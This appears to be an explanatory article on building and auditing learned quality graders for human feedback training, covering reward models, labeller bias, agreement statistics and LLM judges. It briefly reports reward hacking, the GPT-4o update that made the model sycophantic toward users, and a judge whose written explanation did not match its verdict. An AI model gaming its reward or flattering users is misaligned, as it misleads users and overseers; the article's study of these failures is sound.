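# Learned quality graders for human feedback data: building them, improving them with labeller performance, and auditing them for inherited bias

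## What a quality grader does in a human feedback pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People compare or rate a model's responses, and training then makes the kind of response they favoured more likely. Training needs far more judgements than any workforce could supply, so most of them come from a second model, which developers train to predict the judgements people would make.

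The second model is a grader, a learned model that scores the quality of a response, a conversation or a label. The most common kind, the reward model, gives each response a single number. The LLM judge is a language model that grades by writing a verdict. All of this depends on the judgements of labellers, who may be contractors, subject experts or ordinary users. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes the reward model as a proxy for a human standard that is "intangible, inconsistent, and often inaccessible".

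### One comparison, from prompt to chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot that is still in training whether a sourdough starter that smells of nail polish remover is dead. The chatbot generates two responses. Response A correctly explains, in three sentences, that the starter is underfed and that a few days of regular feeding should revive it. Response B is a page long, with headings and a bulleted list, and confidently tells the user to throw the starter away. A labeller reads both and clicks on A. The prompt, the two responses and the click make one preference pair.

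The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline that uses that click. Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on good examples of instructions and answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that can hold a conversation. They then have it write several responses to each of many prompts, collect labellers' comparisons, and train a reward model to predict which response the labellers preferred. The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. No labeller needs to look at these answers, so the sourdough click affects the chatbot only through the grader.

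In the last stage, training usually maximises the grader's score minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities for possible responses have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Without the penalty, the chatbot can drift towards text unlike anything the labellers compared, where the grader's scores are based on little evidence. Researchers call it reward hacking when the output earns higher and higher scores without becoming more useful.

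In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so a grader from one round can influence the labels that go into the next.

Not all training needs this kind of grader. For mathematics and code, a developer can often check an answer by rule, either by comparing it with a known solution or by running a test. Some methods also train the chatbot directly on preference pairs, with the reward model only implicit in the mathematics. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. Most of what people ask a chatbot involves such preferences.

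### From choices to scores

A labeller supplies a choice, while a reward model has to output a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

The probability that a labeller prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1.5 gives about 82%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. If A trails by 1.5, the probability falls to 18%.

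Training uses the formula to infer scores from labellers' choices. The grader starts with roughly arbitrary scores, and for each preference pair the algorithm shifts them to make the labeller's choice more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Suppose a half-trained grader scores Response A at 2.0 and Response B at 0.5, which implies an 82% chance that the labeller will click on A. If the labeller clicks on A, the algorithm widens the gap slightly. If the labeller clicks on B, the algorithm pushes the scores the other way about four and a half times as hard, because the size of the push is proportional to the probability the grader gave to the response that wasn't chosen. Individual labels therefore have more influence when they are surprising, as mistaken labels often are.

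*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed scale behind it, and a rule such as "discard every response below 1.0" has no meaning until someone has worked out what 1.0 corresponds to.

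The probability describes how labellers choose. If 70 of 100 labellers choose Response A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.85, the value at which the formula returns 70%. The grader reproduces that split, whatever the reasons behind it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes the task as inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person, but a single score represents them all as if they were one person's.

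### What graders score, and what the scores are for

Most graders score one response at a time. Grading a whole conversation is harder, because a chatbot's answers can each be acceptable on their own and still contradict each other. Standard preference pairs typically differ only in the final turn, so a grader learns little from them about earlier turns. *MUSIC* (2025) addresses this by training graders with synthetic pairs of conversations that differ at several turns.

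A grader can also score a label. From the prompt, both responses and the labeller's choice, it estimates how likely the choice is to be right. An ordinary reward model can do this without modification. If it scores sourdough response A 2.0 and response B 0.5, a click on A gets 82% and a click on B gets 18%. These figures are the chances that a labeller like those in the training data would click that way. Reading them as the chances that the click is correct assumes that those labellers were generally right.

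The scores have three main uses. One, as in the sourdough example, is as a training signal that steers the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a rare first-hand account of this use, describes how the company combines reward signals from various sources, covering things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and how the relative weights of those signals shape the resulting model.

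Scores can also be used to filter data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, largely from public collections, and trained their final reward models on a selected 26 million. To filter most of the pool, they used a grader from an earlier stage of the project. They kept a pair without relabelling it if the grader confidently predicted its existing label, and checked the uncertain pairs further.

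The third use is to check labellers. A company can use the grader to score each labeller's choices and look for people whose choices often score as improbable. Those people might then get extra training, or closer review by the contractors who check other contractors' work.

Outsiders can rarely tell how a particular laboratory combines these uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored major developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but its section on crowd workers is one paragraph, which lists "preference selection" among their tasks and then covers pay and working conditions. Google (2026), in a summary of the training data for its Gemini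 models, lists human-preference data among what it used after pretraining but does not say there how it turned those data into scores.

Most of the detailed evidence about graders therefore comes from open models, such as the Skywork series, and open datasets, such as the one released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can rerun this work, but it largely covers small systems. The Skywork-Reward-V2 graders have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Verhoeven and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with about one billion. The faults found in such graders are a good reason to test a private grader for the same problems, but they are weaker evidence that it has them to the same degree.

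### Noise and labeller bias

Labeller bias is a consistent tendency in labels to favour something other than the quality being asked about. It differs from noise, which is error with no consistent direction. A teacher marking essays will add up some totals wrongly, but some will be too high and others too low, so over a year these errors roughly cancel. The same teacher may also give neat handwriting a mark or two more than the essay deserves. Marking more essays won't cancel that error, because it always favours the same pupils. On the sourdough question, choosing the wrong response through a slip of the mouse is noise, while a habit of choosing whichever response has headings is labeller bias.

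The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the two need different treatment. Suppose that 70% of careful labellers would choose Response A. If one click in ten is flipped at random to the other response, A's share drops to 66% and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. The grader's preference for A weakens, but it still ranks A first as long as fewer than half the clicks are flipped. More labels help here because they give a more precise estimate of the 66%, which makes the order of the two responses more certain.

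Suppose instead that B's tidy layout is worth 1.2 points to these labellers. The gap becomes 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35, and the share choosing A falls to 41%, so the grader ranks B, the wrong answer, first. Even a million more labels from the same people would not correct the ranking, because they would only make the estimate of 41% more precise.

Learning can tolerate a lot of label noise. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free answer. The scaling trend that their theory predicted still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that noisy labels require more samples before the trend shows clearly. The result depends on the errors being random. Close comparisons were the most likely to flip, but the errors did not systematically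 favour long or flattering answers.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider the opposite case, in which labellers' judgement shifts under prolonged stress, perhaps after long exposure to distressing material. Averaging weakens these shifts if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but if they mostly run in one direction, they survive averaging and can enter the reward model, even when no labeller influences another. Shared working conditions add to the problem, because a thousand labels from people in the same state carry less information than a thousand independent ones. That stress shifts preference labels in this way is still a hypothesis, with a proposed audit to test it, but the same arithmetic applies to a shared bias from any cause.

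### The circularity problem

The main problem with graders is that they learn from the people whose work they are then used to check. For example, a grader might be trained on the choices of labellers who pick the correct sourdough answer, A, only 41% of the time. When a new labeller who bakes picks A, the grader gives that choice a probability of 41%. One such result means nothing, but over several hundred comparisons between plain correct answers and well-laid-out wrong ones, the baker will look less reliable than colleagues who like headings. If the company lets the baker go, the next batch of labels will favour headings slightly more, and the next grader will predict its labellers' choices slightly better. The company's figures improve throughout, even though no one has checked whether the chosen answers are correct.

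The usual test of a grader does not detect this. Developers hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the grader ranks the two responses as the labeller did. Because the same people labelled the training pairs and the held-back pairs, a high score shows that the grader predicts their labels well, but not that the labels are right. Checking whether labellers agree with one another has the same weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that standard quality control based on agreement does not remove a bias that labellers share.

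Something similar happens when the labellers are machines. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for graders of long research reports, takes its correct answers from LLM judges' scores, then uses those answers to test other LLM judges. *DeepResearch RewardBench* acknowledges the worry about circularity, but replies that the two main judges are not among the 19 models under test and that people verified every label. Both precautions help, but neither fully removes the worry. Different language models can share a bias, and the human check has a weakness too. The annotators' agreement began at 63% and rose to about 85% after they discussed their differences. Discussion corrects slips, but it also lets one confident person persuade the rest, and the 85% figure does not show how much each contributed to the rise.

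OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model tended to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and got good results, but its measures included the same clicks. Offline evaluations also generally looked good, and none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

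Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that does not come from the labellers' ordinary habits of choosing. Liu and colleagues set aside labels for which annotators had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have code executed before deciding. Under that rule, someone judging the sourdough answers would have had to look up the smell. They then picked the grader that was most accurate on those labels. Labels like these, made with extra care to check both labellers and graders, are called reference labels.

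## Defining quality and collecting reference labels

Anyone who collects reference labels has to decide what to ask labellers, whether to have them compare responses or rate them one at a time, how many people should judge each item, who to recruit, and what to do when labellers disagree. Ordinary training labels involve the same decisions. A well-documented example is HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2025. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled its 40,476 preference pairs.

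### What to ask

A developer can ask labellers which response is better without defining "better". Similarly, in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had labellers judge the quality of responses and deliberately left quality undefined. Open instructions bring out the variety in what people value, but two labellers may then disagree only because they interpreted the question differently. Detailed guidelines make labels more consistent, but the grader then also learns the guideline writers' idea of quality.

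Wang and colleagues wrote detailed labelling guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference. Labellers first set aside tasks they should not judge, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. They then rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Finally, they compared the two responses, giving priority to overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. They weighed mistakes by their effect rather than their number. For example, if someone asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England and gets both right. Length normally didn't count directly, but labellers who considered two responses tied were to lean towards the shorter one.

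Such rules affect what a grader learns. For programming questions, the guidelines covered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the programming labels scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. A model trained only on the science and mathematics labels reached 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's definition of good code differed from the labellers'.

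Labellers also wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice. A developer can use these reasons to check whether labellers are answering the intended question. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 31% of the reasons contain a word about length or detail, although length was rarely meant to matter. The count includes words such as "comprehensive", which can describe a real merit, so it is a reason to read more closely but doesn't prove that labellers ignored the rules.

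### Comparisons or ratings

A rating describes a response on its own, so if 4 means "mostly helpful", a developer can discard every response rated below 4. Comparisons have no such fixed scale, but they can distinguish between responses that receive the same rating. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of judgement on the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers offered no "equally good" option because they wanted labellers to look closely at small differences. However, when labellers have to choose between equally good responses, some of their labels will be guesses.

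Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage in reliability for either comparisons or ratings in a study for the 2025 COMEDI workshop, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. In the study, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two students assigned to each pair. Each student rated the responses singly and compared them in pairs, at different times and in a different order. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs when comparing, and on 54% when the researchers worked out preferences from their ratings. But comparisons also produced more contradictions, in which one student chose A and the other chose B (19% against 14%).

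The two formats produced different labels. A student's ratings and comparisons implied the same preference for only 60% of pairs. The pairs that strongly divided people in one format were mostly different from those that did so in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Very few pairs were ambiguous in both formats, so a disputed label may result from how the developer asked the question. Pooling the two sets of labels did not resolve the disputes.

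In HelpSteer2-Preference, the correlation between comparisons and the gap in ratings was 0.90, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev found 0.55. The procedures probably explain much of the difference. NVIDIA's labellers rated both responses just before comparing them, which encourages people to stay consistent with what they have just written. The 0.90 is also based on averages over several labellers, with outliers removed. A developer who wants ratings as an independent check on comparisons should collect them in a separate session.

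### How many labellers, and which ones

Using one labeller per item is cheapest, but people are inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on labeller disagreement, cites a finding that labellers contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Adding labellers reduces this noise. If each person independently picks the better response 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%.

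Extra labellers make a shared bias worse. If only 41% of labellers choose the correct answer, as in the sourdough example, a majority of three will choose it 37% of the time and a majority of five 33%. In such cases, the main benefit of several labels per item is that they show where people disagree.

The choice of labellers matters more for some questions than for others. Xu and Jurgens report that people with different political attitudes tend to judge toxic language differently, and that community members label gang-related language differently from academics. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic differences explain little of the variation in labels. For factual questions, expertise matters most, and a majority vote can override the experts when they are outnumbered.

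For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA required labellers to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English questions. It set no such requirement for general questions. About 85% of the people who labelled those were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so the dataset's labels for general helpfulness largely reflect the judgments of people in three countries.

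NVIDIA banned its labellers from using language models. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried models as labellers and found that the models agreed with one another more than the students did. Most of these comparisons were between two versions of the same model, so high agreement is unsurprising. The models' labels matched the students' only moderately. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people rose with size, so current models may do better.

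### From several judgements to one label

In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, but labellers could mark both responses as invalid, and one such mark removed the pair. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number.

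The dataset card for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* gives a simple example, a request for a program that scrambles text. Three labellers gave −1, −3 and −2, so the final label is −2. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure for HelpSteer2-Preference and give an example of a pair they dropped. Its scores were −3, −1, 2 and 3, and they dropped it because even the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points.

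Suppose Response 1 is the correct answer to the sourdough question, and five labellers give scores of −3, −2, −2, 2 and 3. The closest three scores are −3, −2 and −2, so the final label is −2, a clear win for the correct answer. That label doesn't reflect the scores of the two labellers who firmly disagreed. If all the signs were reversed, the procedure would also discard two scores, but from the labellers who were right.

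### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two labellers give the same answer. But people who both favour one answer will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two labellers agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each picks Response A 70% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both would pick B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

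κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa does not measure correctness. For example, two labellers who always choose the response with headings have a kappa of 1, even if many of their choices are wrong.

On a scale such as NVIDIA's, plain kappa treats −3 against −2 as just as bad as −3 against 3. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a gap of three steps is penalized nine times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. If two labellers give identical scores on half the pairs and differ by one step on the rest, the average observed penalty is 0.5. If the average penalty expected by chance is 5, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/5 =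 0.90.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference and call the reliability strong. They credit it partly to strict recruitment and quality control, and partly to removing outlying judgements and high-disagreement pairs. They therefore calculated the kappa after removing much of the disagreement, and they give no figure for the raw labels.

Removing disputed labels can greatly raise measured agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. Keeping the closest three judgements and dropping the widest disagreements raised it to 0.843, and then removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. In the COMEDI study, Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the most disputed items, which raised the students' weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons and from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings.

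Filtering out disagreements can produce a high kappa even when labellers are guessing. If three labellers scored every pair by rolling a die, with one face for each of the six scores, their true agreement would be zero. Dropping every pair whose scores span more than two points would discard 72% of the data and raise the weighted kappa to about 0.8. NVIDIA's labellers were clearly not guessing, since the same rule removed only 10% of HelpSteer2-Preference. But the filtered kappa of 0.89 doesn't measure how far people agree about quality. Judging that requires the raw kappa and the share of data that the filter removed.

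### One scale, two vendors

Scale AI supplied the labellers for the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and the translation company Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. The final labels from Scale AI's labellers cluster near −2 and 2, while those from Translated's labellers cluster near 0.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its labellers, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, when chatbots were weaker and people may have asked them simpler things.

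Neither explanation fits all of NVIDIA's data. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet Scale AI's labellers expressed strong preferences on them, which suggests that the vendor explains the difference. But Scale AI's labellers also worked on HelpSteer2-Preference, whose prompts came from ShareGPT and whose labels cluster near 0. Both vendors would have to label the same pairs to settle the question.

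When NVIDIA trains its reward models, it weights each pair by the strength of the preference, so a pair marked "better" counts twice as much as one marked "slightly better". If one vendor's training leads its labellers to mark stronger preferences, that vendor's labels get extra weight.

### When disagreement is an error

Labellers can disagree about facts or about taste. For example, evidence could correct a labeller who is wrong about whether a sourdough starter that smells of nail polish remover can be saved, but two careful people can go on disagreeing about whether the explanation should take three sentences or a page. A single click can reflect both kinds of judgement. A preference for detail is legitimate when both answers are correct, but it becomes labeller bias when it leads someone to choose a wrong answer because it is longer.

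Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the causes of such disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*. They used individual labels from MultiPref, which has four labellers per pair, and from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's earlier set of ratings, with its high-disagreement items put back. Excluding slight differences, labellers disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raw weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

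The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for each. Verbosity played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of cases, the two responses answered different reasonable readings of an unclear prompt. Errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, people also disagreed about when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6), but they suggest that carelessness does not explain most of the disagreement.

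Xu and Jurgens distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. A developer can look for the difference by giving labellers some of the same items again. If their answers change, the disagreement was at least partly noise. If the same people keep taking the same side, the disagreement is stable, and their written reasons may show whether it is about facts or values.

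Deleting pairs that labellers disagree on makes sense when the disagreement comes from carelessness and nobody can establish the right answer. But when labellers differ in what they value, deletion removes the evidence of that difference. Majority voting loses the same information, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split produce the same label. A grader trained on the resulting data will still have to score divisive responses, but nothing in that data shows what kinds of responses are divisive.

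Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score one response clearly higher than the other on pairs that divided labellers, much as they do on pairs where labellers agreed. They measured how well the difference between the two scores distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every ordinary reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not help. An LLM judge had the same problem, picking a winner in 74% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

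Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. One version estimates an average and a variance, so a response that some people love and others hate can have the same average as a mediocre one but a much larger variance. This version predicted individual preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Its score for spotting divided pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but far too low to identify individual divided pairs reliably. Xu and Jurgens describe another approach, in which a model predicts how each labeller or group would answer and the developer explicitly chooses which of those predictions should count.

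When labellers disagree about a fact, someone should look it up and record the evidence instead of counting votes. When they disagree about taste or values, the reference label should be the split itself, such as three for A and two for B, so that a later check can penalise a grader for being too certain. Both approaches require the individual judgements. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally published with only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to release the individual ones. NVIDIA publishes at most three judgements per pair for HelpSteer3-Preference, so outsiders cannot see the ones it removed as outliers.

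## Training a grader to score responses and conversations

Most graders start as language models that can already respond to prompts. Developers then train them further on human labels, and the grader's design depends largely on the kind of label collected.

| Design | What it reads | What it produces | When the loss is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one response | A number with no fixed scale | The rejected response scores higher than the chosen one |
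| Regression model | A prompt and one response | A predicted rating, such as 3.2 out of 4 | The prediction is far from the labeller's rating |
| Ordinal model | A prompt and one response | A probability for each quality level | The probabilities conflict with the labelled level or order |
| Trained LLM judge | A prompt and, usually, two responses | A written verdict | Wrong verdicts remain as likely as right ones |

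### Scalar models

To build a scalar reward model, developers add a small layer of new weights to a language model. The model reads the prompt and the response, and the new layer converts its internal state at the end of the response into one score. During training, the model scores both responses in a preference pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that the labeller chose a given response. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice.

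Suppose the grader gives the correct sourdough answer 1.2 and the long, wrong one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability that a labeller prefers the correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69

The loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37 if the labeller chose it, and −ln(0.31) = 1.17 if the labeller chose the other answer.

This loss ignores how strongly the labeller preferred one response. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) tests two ways to include that strength, rated from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). One multiplies the loss by the strength, so a "much better" label raises the loss from 0.37 to 1.11. The other subtracts the strength from the score difference before applying the formula, so the same label changes the difference from 0.8 to −2.2 and raises the loss to 2.31, as if the grader had ranked the pair wrongly. Subtraction therefore pushes the scores of such a pair at least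 three points apart, while multiplication sets no minimum distance.

A scalar model's main weakness is still that its scores have no fixed scale. The scores from Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark.

### Regression models

A regression model has the same kind of added layer, but it learns to predict a rating. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on helpfulness ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the rating. For a response that labellers rated 4, a prediction of 3.2 gives a loss of 0.64, and a prediction of 2 gives a loss of 4.

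The predictions keep the fixed scale of the ratings, but squared error pulls them towards the average when labellers disagree. If half rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the prediction that minimises the error is 2, a rating that nobody gave. The loss also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although labellers may not use the scale that way.

### Bradley–Terry and regression on matched data

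Wang and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so they could test these two designs on matched data, which earlier public datasets did not allow. They trained every grader from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested each one on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse response.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
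| Regression on ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, subtracting strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, multiplying by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then Bradley–Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best regression model scored only 0.3 points higher than the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch, too little to favour either design. Making good use of preference strength mattered more, adding 1.2 points to the Bradley–Terry score. Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked best, which suggests that each format provides information the other lacks. Wang and colleagues then moved the combined model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them, and reached 94.1.

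Some of RewardBench's "correct" answers come from GPT-4 rather than people. On the difficult chat questions, Wang and colleagues' best grader was within about two points of a rival from the Skywork series when people had supplied the labels, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points when GPT-4 had. The rival's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so it may simply have been better at predicting GPT-4.

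The grader also worked as a training signal. A chatbot trained with it improved from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Its answers on another benchmark became 27% longer on average, and longer answers could have raised its scores. But it also improved from 38.1 to 57.6 on a benchmark that corrects for length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers on all three benchmarks, so these results are not direct evidence that people preferred the new answers.

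### Ordinal models

An ordinal model gives a probability to each of several ordered levels. The design in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has nine levels and needs no extra layer on the language model. Given the prompt and a response, the language model assigns a probability to every word or symbol it could write next. The method rescales the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 so that they add up to 1.

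Ordinary preference pairs are enough to train it. With three levels instead of nine, suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rejected response | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The chosen response scores higher if it is at level 2 and the rejected response is at level 1, or if it is at level 3 and the rejected response is at level 1 or 2. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63, and the loss is −ln(0.63) = 0.46. To score a single response, the method averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 2.5 for the chosen response and 1.7 for the rejected one.

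Like the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built, this design can represent doubt or disagreement as a wide spread. It was also slightly more accurate than training with the Bradley–Terry loss. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with that loss instead, its results fell by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks.

Preference pairs alone do not define what each score level means, so the researchers added labels that marked responses as bad (levels 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). With these labels, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark of correctness but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the mixed results came from the labels, which an AI model produced with only simple manual correction. A meaningful scale therefore depends on careful labelling.

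### LLM judges that learn to write verdicts

An LLM judge reads both responses and writes an explanation followed by a choice. A preference pair contains the right choice but no explanation. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) solves this with Con-J, a method in which the judge writes its own training examples.

The conference version, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025), uses the example of a box with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. One answer correctly gives the height as 6 decimetres, and the other gives 5. Con-J asks the untrained judge to compare the answers eight times, with some randomness so that the verdicts can differ. The human label shows which verdicts are correct, and Con-J pairs correct verdicts with incorrect ones.

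Sometimes all eight verdicts agree, so there are no opposing verdicts to pair. Con-J therefore also prompts the judge twice, once with a true hint about which answer is better and once with a false one, and has it write a verdict to match each hint. This always gives a usable pair, but the judge writes the explanations to justify a conclusion it was given in advance.

Con-J then trains the judge with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct verdict in each pair more likely relative to the incorrect one. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but each verdict's score is replaced by the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, multiplied by a constant. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. With a constant of 0.1, the loss is 0.63 when the correct verdict has become twice as likely and the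 incorrect one half as likely.

Ye and colleagues compared Con-J with a scalar model trained from the same seven-billion-parameter language model on the same human preferences. Con-J agreed with labellers on 72.4% of creative writing pairs, against 69.4% for the scalar model. Its leads in mathematics (85.0% against 84.8%) and code (70.1% against 69.4%) were not statistically significant. Training on incorrect verdicts as well as correct ones was essential to Con-J's performance. A judge trained only to imitate correct verdicts reached 54.6% on creative writing, barely better than the untrained judge's 53.6%. Ye and colleagues suggest that imitation mostly teaches the usual wording of a verdict, which is much the same whether the verdict is right or wrong.

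Training a judge to imitate human explanations has not worked especially well. Wang and colleagues trained a judge to reproduce their labellers' choices and written reasons, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version that learned only the choices. They had only about 6,600 examples, with free-form explanations, so a larger or more structured set might give a different result.

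A judge's explanation may not be an accurate record of how it decided. As Con-J was trained further, GPT-4o rated its explanations as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. One question was how many metres soldiers had to build on each of the last two days to finish a line. Con-J correctly chose the answer of 475 over 700, but its explanation called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate". This probably happens because the human labels cover only the choice, so training improves the choice faster than the reasoning.

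Explanations may still make a judge less sensitive to bias in its training data. Ye and colleagues took mathematics pairs in which one answer was correct, rewrote a share of them so that the correct answers also had a particular style or extra repetition, and tested the graders on pairs with the opposite pattern. Con-J did better than the scalar model. It also did significantly better than a version of itself trained without explanations, once the rewritten share exceeded 20% for style or 33% for repetition. This is encouraging, but the biases were artificial, and a judge can work out the answer to a mathematics problem independently, whereas on a question of taste it may have only the biased training data to rely on.

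Other methods get their verdicts from a stronger model. *FairJudge* (2026) pairs a stronger judge's verdict, treated as the better one, with a verdict from a weaker judge or the judge being trained. The pairs need no human labels, but the judge being trained can also learn the stronger judge's mistakes.

The amount of computation also matters when choosing between designs. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar or regression score takes about as much computation as generating one token (a word or part of a word), while a written verdict can take hundreds of tokens. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning, regression models for filtering data, and written verdicts for helping human reviewers.

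### Scoring a conversation

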